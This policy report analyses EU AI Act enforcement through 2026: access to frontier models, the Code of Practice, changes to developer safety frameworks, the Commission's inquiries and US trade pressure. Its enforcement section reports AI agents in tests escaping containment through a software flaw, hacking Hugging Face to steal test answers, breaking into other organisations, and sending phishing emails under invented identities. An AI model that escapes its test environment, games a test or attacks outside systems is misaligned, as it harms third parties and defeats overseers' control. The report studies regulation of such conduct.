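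The British institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. According to CEPS, it soon reported that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. The institute had no legal right to access the model, but its testers produced results that were useful to Anthropic. This was probably a greater advantage in April than a legal power that would not begin until August.

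The EU took much longer. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, members complained that EU rules could not deal with the security risks of such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. EU officials travelled to San Francisco for talks, and in late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. The two sides kept arguing for months about the type and scope of access, and the June 2026 export order complicated the talks further, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) explains. Some outlets, including Techzine, had reported the May offer as if ENISA already had the model.

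On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA would not get it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute did not get it either. The institute's access had depended on Anthropic's goodwill since April.

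It is unclear whether the AI Act helped the EU get access. DCOD's *Claude Mythos s'ouvre à l'Europe et accélère la chasse aux bugs* (2026) presents the offer to ENISA, made two months before the Commission could demand access, as a move to get ahead of the law. The timing fits that reading, but the article also reports that Anthropic was then extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which suggests that ENISA benefited from a general expansion. When access came, more than a month after the Commission's powers had begun, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

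ENISA could assist with an evaluation under the Act, since it already supports the Commission's department for digital policy. But it wanted Mythos partly as a tool for European defenders, and the power to demand access does not cover that use. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how well that power would work, but better evidence that the EU was behind the American companies and the British institute without it.

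### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, they wrote that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no other government. The US National Security Agency had issued a public warning three days earlier, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with valuable data to change their encryption too, according to 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026). The Record reported that the United States had briefed the British agency.

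No public account mentions the Commission, the AI Office or ENISA being told of the weaknesses before the public was. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) names only the US government as having been informed. European intelligence services may have been warned privately, since such services share secrets without announcing it.

The companies probably broke no EU rule by this. A mathematical flaw that has always existed is not obviously a "serious incident", and the Act's scope is least certain for unreleased models like these. Secrecy was also sensible, because each additional government that knows of such a flaw makes a leak more likely. But the finding was evidence that a model could do something dangerous, which is what the AI Office exists to find out about. The developers decided which authority to tell, and they told the one in their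 home country.

### How much rests on developers' own declarations

In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's national leaders about the AI Act. They complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing use and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In June, CEPS had similarly called for an AI Office that could test models' cyberattack abilities itself.

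The AI Office relies largely on what developers report about themselves, though there are some checks. The Commission can fine a developer for false or incomplete answers, and employees can report misconduct confidentially through a whistleblower tool. The Code of Practice also asks its signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission asked developers about this in its first formal requests for information. Self-reporting is normal in regulation, and banks and drug companies also produce most of the evidence about themselves. However, their regulators can usually visit the premises, while the AI Office has no such right for a model as such.

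Computing use is the easier of the letter's two examples to check. Training compute is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × training time in seconds

In a hypothetical case, 50,000 chips that can each perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. The AI Office could request purchase records, cloud bills or electricity data and check whether they are consistent with the total the developer declared. The calculation is rough because companies use the same chips for other work and can spread a training run across several sites.

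However, a precise compute figure matters little for the largest models. The developer in the example could report a tenth of its true total and still be at three times the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Verification matters more for models near the threshold and for distilled models, whose training compute is a poor guide to their abilities. Testing these models directly is more informative.

Test results are statistically easy to check. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the true rate is 30%. The AI Office could test the model on 50 similar tasks drawn at random, which a small team could easily do, and investigate if it solved ten or more. This rule would trigger an investigation about 96% of the time at a true rate of 30%, but only about 2% of the time if the developer's figure were right.

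It is difficult to get a model to do its best in a test. Its performance depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that testers give it, and skilled testers get much better results than beginners. If the AI Office tests a model badly, it will record a low score that seems to confirm the developer's reassuring report. The office would also need a version of the model without its usual filters, as the British institute had for its December test, because otherwise the results would reflect the filters rather than the model's abilities.

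The AI Office cannot check some claims through access to the model alone. A developer may say that it guards its model files well, or that it monitors how its own staff use unreleased models. Checking this means inspecting the company's systems and talking to its employees, which the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to do than officials in Brussels. The AI Office could use their work, because it has the right to request whatever information it needs to assess compliance. That could include asking the developer for passages removed from the evaluators' work before publication. A developer that disliked the result could respond by inviting fewer evaluators, unless the Commission also insisted that it keep them.

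## Have developers changed their conduct because of EU rules?

Developers that signed the Code of Practice report to the AI Office in a format the Code prescribes. If EU rules have changed how they treat frontier models, the change should show in the safety documents they have published since the Code appeared in July 2025.

### Drafting the Code

The AI Act sets duties for developers of models with systemic risk but does not specify how to meet them. Independent experts began working out the methods in September 2024. Thirteen of them led four working groups, and about 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups took part, according to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical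 safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

The experts rewrote the text heavily between drafts. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that even passages they had left alone might still change. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 2 commitments for all general-purpose models and 16 more for models with systemic risk. It had no performance indicators, the measurable targets that would have let outsiders check a company's compliance. The chairs said these would not return and tightened the reporting commitments instead.

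The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Its safety chapter has ten commitments, according to LexBlog's summary. Fewer commitments need not mean less work, because drafters can merge them. The copyright chapter became stricter. In several places the drafters replaced a promise of "best efforts" with an unqualified commitment, according to *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

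Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, accuse the Commission of favouring a few American companies towards the end of the drafting. They write that these companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text while pressing for a weaker Code. Their article is an opinion piece and does not trace any clause to a company's request. But the companies clearly had leverage, because some officials measured the Code's success by how many major companies would sign it.

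CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, acknowledged that the drafters of the code of practice had streamlined its safety measures but still called the final text too prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### From framework to incident report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety chapter covers the four duties in Article 55. A developer first writes a framework, a standing set of rules for how it will assess and limit systemic risk in all its frontier models. It then lists the systemic risks of each model, including any it finds beyond the four that are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election. It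 estimates how serious each risk is from tests of the model, outside data and written scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The developer must also define how much risk it will accept. The Code lets each company choose the level, and companies usually describe it in tiers of model ability. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing the Code with companies' own policies, signatories promise to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards. It must also protect the model's files from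 theft for as long as the model exists.

Before putting the model on the market, the developer writes a report for the AI Office on its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators should also test the model, unless the developer can show that it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must report serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. For example, the developer has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 to report a death.

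Signatories must also name who oversees systemic risk, who owns each risk, who monitors it and who checks that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment, appeared in October 2026. By then, signatories had been bound by it for more than a year without a settled account of what it required.

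### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. Most of these companies do not build frontier models, so little of the safety chapter applies to them.

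xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright. Meta had said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and it confirmed its refusal on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

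EU regulators will treat adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, and signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods satisfy the Act, and that the Commission has announced stricter checks for them. Because signing takes little effort and reduces legal risk, what signatories did afterwards is better evidence of whether the rules changed their conduct.

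### Google's framework before and after the Code

Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in February 2025, five months before the final Code, and version 3.0, titled *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code. The table compares the two versions. A "safety case" is a written argument that a model's risks are low enough.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Closer to the Code? |
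|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, faster AI research, models that deceive their overseers | The same, plus harmful manipulation | Yes |
| Acceptable risk | No separate criteria | Written criteria for every risk except loss of control | Yes |
| Timing of assessments | "Regularly" | At a new frontier model's first external release, and after significant gains in ability | Yes |
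| Safety case for models with dangerous abilities | Before general release | Before any external release, and before large-scale internal use if the model could speed up AI research | Yes |
| Review of the framework | "Periodically" | At least once a year, including whether Google has followed it | Yes |
| If safeguards fall short | Google may put release or further development on hold | No mention of putting development on hold | No |
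| Who decides | Three named internal councils | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No |
| Telling governments | Google "aims" to share information about an unmitigated and material risk to the public | Nearly the same | No change |

Some of the new wording is hard to explain without EU law. In version 3.0, Google describes the risks as arising from "high-impact capabilities", the Act's test for models with systemic risk, and promises to check each year whether the framework is appropriate for managing "systemic risk". Neither phrase appears in the main text of version 2.0. Harmful manipulation, the new risk category in version 3.0, is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Google does not mention the EU in version 3.0, and Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the update to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice.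 Those reasons may also be true, but the shared vocabulary suggests that someone at Google had the Act or the Code in mind.

Other changes made Google's limits harder to check. In February, one threshold covered models that substantially sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. In September, Google dropped that figure and removed a separate threshold for models that could cheaply automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. Under the new criteria, if rivals already sell equally capable models with few safeguards, Google can count that as a reason to release its own.

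The changes apply worldwide, since neither version of Google's framework limits any assessment or safeguard to Europe. A Brazilian user of Gemini therefore benefits from a manipulation test as much as a Belgian user does. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for work done early in a model's development. But the framework records what Google intends to do, so it cannot show that the company ran more tests than it otherwise would have.

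Google moved closer to the Code again in April 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out five steps: identify risks, assess them without safeguards, add safeguards, assess what remains, and decide whether to accept it. It also introduces lower thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes both changes and the stronger protection of model files. It describes the new governance section as thin, because Google does not say who can block a release, and criticises the promise to involve outsiders only "as needed". The Code is much more demanding on both points. Google may give the AI Office more detail in private, since signatories have to publish only summaries.

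### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their voluntary policies and wrote new documents for regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows that in November 2025, both companies' main frameworks still dated from April and May, before the Code was final. Anthropic did not publish its Frontier Compliance Framework until December 2025, and OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May 2026, ten months after signing the Code.

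The clearest sign of EU influence in both documents is again their coverage of manipulation. OpenAI removed manipulation from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (2026). OpenAI's 2026 document, which is meant to meet both the EU Code and California's SB 53, covers it again. The California law has no such category, so the Code is probably the reason. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy do not (Anthropic, 2026).

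OpenAI has done little with the manipulation category so far. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may work better, because influence campaigns depend on how people use a model, but without tiers the AI Office has no threshold to hold the company to.

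OpenAI also limits some promises to Europe. It assesses risks for every model that either law covers, but its promise to update a model's report when new evidence undermines the conclusions applies only to models under the AI Act. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

### Meta, and the companies that did not sign

Meta must comply with the same Act but did not sign the Code, so it is a natural comparison. It published a safety framework in early 2025 and revised it on 14 July, four days after the Code appeared. The revised framework focuses on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and has no categories for manipulation or loss of control. Two months later, Google's framework covered all four of the Code's risks.

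This gap overstates the Code's effect, because companies that already did most of what the Code required had less reason to refuse it. Before the Code, Meta covered two of the four risks and Google covered three, if Google's section on deceptive models counts as covering loss of control. If neither company would have changed its framework without the Code, the Code accounts for only one of the two categories that now separate them. Even that estimate is generous, because Meta's July framework predates the Act's duties and so cannot show how Meta responded to them.

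The evidence from the other companies is weaker. xAI had only a draft framework in early 2025 and published a full one on 20 August, less than three weeks after it appeared among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute lists frameworks for all five American developers it examined and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These three also sell or give away models that Europeans use, so the Act alone has evidently not been enough to make them publish frameworks.

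*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closest to a scorecard. Its researchers score frameworks from 0% to 100% on many criteria. A company gets 0% if it does not mention a subject, 25% for sparse information and 75% for a thorough treatment with minor gaps. The criteria resemble parts of the Code, but the researchers leave matching the two properly to future work. The scores depend on what companies write, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly, and one with a detailed framework that its engineers ignore would score well.

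### Three other explanations

The companies might have changed without the EU. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had done so by March 2025, including Meta. The Code's drafters borrowed from this existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing.

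The companies' statements support either view. When they signed, OpenAI wrote in *A primer on the EU AI Act* that the Code reinforced measures OpenAI had pioneered, and Anthropic said the Code advanced values the company had long championed. A year later, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". The companies had reason to look like pioneers when they signed and responsive when they faced their first inspections.

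American state laws explain some of the timing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes how Anthropic released its compliance framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect and presented it as a response to that law. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But state laws don't explain Google's changes well. Google published version 3.0 a week before California's governor signed SB 53, and the law would not have required a manipulation category. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and "mirror industrial practice". Company policy probably shaped both the state laws and the EU Code, which makes it harder to credit either with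 later changes in company policy.

Commercial motives can encourage or discourage safety commitments. Business customers and insurers prefer developers that look careful, which gives companies a reason to publish safety policies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that investors and computing suppliers will not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. Neither motive explains why Google adopted the Act's vocabulary. If commercial pressure mainly weakens voluntary promises, the Code's most important effect could be to stop companies from withdrawing them, and a comparison of new commitments would miss this effect.

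These explanations compete most directly over outside evaluation. The Code has called for independent evaluators since July 2025. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI and Anthropic did not let outside evaluators work inside their companies until that autumn. By then the Commission could fine developers, but the companies' agents had also attacked outside organisations over the summer. The incidents and the public alarm explain the sudden change better than a Code that had been in place for more than a year, though the new enforcement powers may have helped.

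### Evidence that could settle the question

The Act's transition period helps test whether the law changes developers' conduct, because models already on the EU market before August 2025 have two extra years to comply. If a developer arranges outside evaluation for a new model but not for an older one of similar ability that it still sells, the Act is the likely cause. A developer that only wanted to look responsible would not treat the two models differently because of that date.

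The two sets of documents that OpenAI and Anthropic keep also offer a way to test whether the law affects their conduct. If OpenAI weakened a promise in its Preparedness Framework but kept it in its Frontier Governance Framework, the law would be holding the company to something it no longer wanted to do. Either EU or Californian law could be responsible, so promises that only the EU requires are the most informative.

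Internal records would be even better evidence. The Commission can request test logs, budgets and minutes of release decisions. The dates on these records would show whether a safety team acted before or after the company's lawyers raised the Code. Manipulation is the best subject to ask about, because the EU Code covers it and California's law does not. If a developer began testing for manipulation because of the Code, then delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the results, the change would have few other plausible causes.

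## How has the Commission used its powers so far?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had asked more than 30 companies for information, but it had not announced an evaluation of any model, ordered a developer to change anything or imposed a fine. Its most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

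### What the agents did

OpenAI disclosed its case in July. It had been testing two models, including its flagship, Sol, in a closed environment. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to their test, according to The Next Web. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700.

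Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. A setup error at Irregular, the company's testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the agents did not have to escape it. Claude got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that testers had told the models they were in a simulation and that the models discounted evidence to the contrary.

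A regulator would judge these cases differently. Leaving a test connected to the internet is an ordinary mistake that a routine check should catch. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unreported flaw, and it is harder to say whether OpenAI should have expected its models to find one.

### The first requests, in August

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, and that they would decide whether to "follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the officials did not pass the warning on to Parliament.

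The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026) were already reporting the requests on 26 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which probably explains the mistake.

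The AI Office required the developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about safety. It asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and equipment that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

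The other questions were about copyright and training data. More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, these companies had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions. AFP and Borak give the same number of companies for all the requests combined, so the safety questions probably went to a small group of them.

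A company that had ignored informal questions for a year would now risk a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a further request, and could fine the company if that also went unanswered. Some of the 30 may have had a good reason not to answer, if their models fall under the later deadline for older models.

### From general questions to the incidents

The Commission did not name the recipients until October. Virkkunen then said in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies' answers will be an early test of whether the Act's powers work on developers with few assets in Europe. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied to the first requests, but did not say whether that included the Chinese ones.

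The Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). But in a speech that day, Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. The October reports may therefore describe the August letters, with two recipients now named.

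Sources disagree about when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's anonymous sources say October. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions to both companies "last Friday", which was 6 November by ECO's account. Her statement is better evidence because she spoke on the record and only days after the event, but the office may also have written in October.

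The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. An Australian case supports her account. In June an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers can report only the incidents they detect, and they may be unable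 to monitor an agent that has left its test environment.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, the only source that gives a date. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. That was still the Commission's position two days later, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

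| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Informal talks with developers | Done, and continuing |
| Requests for information | Sent to more than 30 companies from 24 August, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Formal proceedings | Planned for December or January, according to anonymous sources; none opened |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None announced |
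| Order to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw a model | None announced |
| Fine | None |

Opening proceedings would mean that officials considered the answers unsatisfactory enough to build a case, but not that the Commission had found a breach.

It is unclear why the reported plan covers only two companies. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that she knew of incidents at other companies. Meta is outside the Code of Practice, so it should be facing closer checks than the two companies in the plan. Meta's case may be less serious, or the AI Office may not have the staff for a third inquiry.

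### What would count as a breach

A break-in by an AI agent does not by itself violate the AI Act, because a careful developer can still have an accident. The Commission has to show that the company's precautions or incident reports fell short.

It must also show that the Act applied to the model when the incident happened. The lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemptions for research and testing cover both incidents. But the testing exemption ends once a model is on sale in the EU, and one of OpenAI's two models was Sol. If Europeans could already use Sol in July, OpenAI would have to defend its test precautions for that model, even if the other was exempt.

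The questions about Europe also have a legal purpose, because systemic risk depends on the effect on the EU market. If an agent had attacked a company in the EU, the Commission could more easily argue that the risk fell under its authority, though it does not need a European victim to show that a developer assessed its risks badly.

Another difficulty is that both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place, so a developer would have a serious argument against a fine for something it did in July. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what the companies did after that date. If OpenAI had continued to run similar tests in August with the same weak containment, that would be a breach under the new regime.

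Late reporting might be the easiest violation to prove. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with its model. Officials would only need to compare the date the company learned of the breach with the date it reported it. The two companies' early warnings in July make this charge unlikely for the best-known incidents, but it could apply to incidents the Commission first read about in the press.

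To impose a fine, the Commission must also prove intent or negligence. Anthropic's misconfigured test looks like negligence, but Anthropic can point out that its contractor made the mistake. OpenAI can say that it did not know about the software flaw. The Commission would answer that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it should have planned for one that succeeded. The AI Office can request OpenAI's internal forecasts of Sol's abilities, which would show how surprised the company was.

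### How fast the Commission moved on Grok

The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online services since 2023. One of its cases concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people can use on the social network X. The central question, similar to the one facing OpenAI, is whether the company assessed and reduced the risks of its AI before the harm occurred.

In September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic posts by Grok. At the end of December, X users began to use Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January, about a month after the scandal began, it opened formal proceedings. The Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings over the attack on Hugging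 Face more than four months after OpenAI disclosed it.

The facts explain part of the difference. Anyone with an X account could see the images, while OpenAI holds the evidence about its test. The public was also using the Grok feature, so X could not claim it was research. The Commission had more than two years' experience with the DSA and already had an open case against X.

The early months of the DSA are therefore a fairer comparison. Its strictest duties began to apply to X in late August 2023. The Commission sent X its first request for information seven weeks later, in October, and opened proceedings on 18 December. The AI Office sent its first requests after three weeks. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, roughly as long as the Commission took with X.

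The rest of the X case moved slowly. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it opened the case. The fine covered misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The Commission had still not decided the part of the case about illegal content. At the same speed, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced their models several times.

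In mid-January 2026, before the Commission had opened proceedings and long before any penalty, X restricted Grok's editing of images of real people. It blocked some requests only in countries where the images were illegal. Several other governments, including those of Britain, Indonesia and Malaysia, were also putting pressure on X, so the Commission was not solely responsible for the changes. The episode suggests that pressure from several governments over a scandal can change a product within weeks, although the company may limit part of the change to the countries that demanded it.

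The Commission has also been willing to fine large American companies under its other digital laws. Besides fining X, it decided in the summer of 2026 to fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. This makes an AI Act fine more plausible, but both companies were breaking rules that Commission officials had spent years interpreting. An AI Act case would be the first to test the meaning of "systemic risk" in court, and the Commission might hesitate to bring a case it could lose.

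### Constructive dialogue or early penalties

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible afterwards. Developers noticed the same attitude before August, and Mätzler describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative".

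There are good reasons for this. The rules are new, and developers know far more than the AI Office about which safeguards work. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own accidents also has to avoid discouraging those reports. If Anthropic's disclosure leads directly to a fine, the next company that finds a strange connection in its logs may be slower to treat it as serious. The Commission can reduce this risk by penalising concealment more severely than the accident itself.

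Critics think the Commission has been too patient. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations urged it in a letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system would lose credibility if it never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups used their open letter in November to ask the EU to follow up its questions with every remaining step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

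The Commission is not yet late by Touzet's measure, because six months from the start of enforcement is 2 February 2027. Proceedings in December or January would fall just within that period. Her stronger point is that regulators should look into a risk before it causes a visible accident, and the Commission's record so far supports her concern. Its August questions covered security and monitoring in general, but all the reported plans for formal action concern cyberattacks that the companies had already made public. Nobody has reported a similar inquiry into biological weapons or manipulation, although both are on the Code's list of risks.

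The copyright requests are evidence against relying on dialogue alone. The Commission had spent a year encouraging developers to publish summaries of their training content, one of the Act's least burdensome duties, and still had to send formal demands. Dialogue worked better with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both warned the Commission early about their best-known incidents, but it still left the Commission without a full count of incidents.

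Much of the dispute is about whether the Commission should punish a company soon, but it could act without punishing anyone by evaluating a model. It would not need to prove a breach, and the evaluation could lead it to order a safeguard. The AI Office could test how reliably the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell stay inside a closed environment.

Such a test would be risky for the AI Office as well. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills when its agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, according to Wright, an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour. If the AI Office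 ran the same test without a comparable team, it could cause the kind of incident it is investigating.

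## Can the United States weaken or override EU rules?

The US government cannot amend the AI Act or annul a fine under it. But it can make enforcement expensive for Europe, mainly through tariffs, and it can stop American developers from supplying their models to Europeans. In an August 2025 post, Donald Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

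### Tariff threats over digital rules

In February 2025 Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and European taxes on digital services, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Steptoe estimates that complying with the two laws costs American companies up to $50 billion a year, assuming that they spend 2% of their global revenue on compliance.

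The United States and the EU made a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025. It capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, but the dispute over digital rules continued. In December Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said he was "disappointed" that the EU had not moderated its enforcement, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that his office also threatened to retaliate against European companies. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

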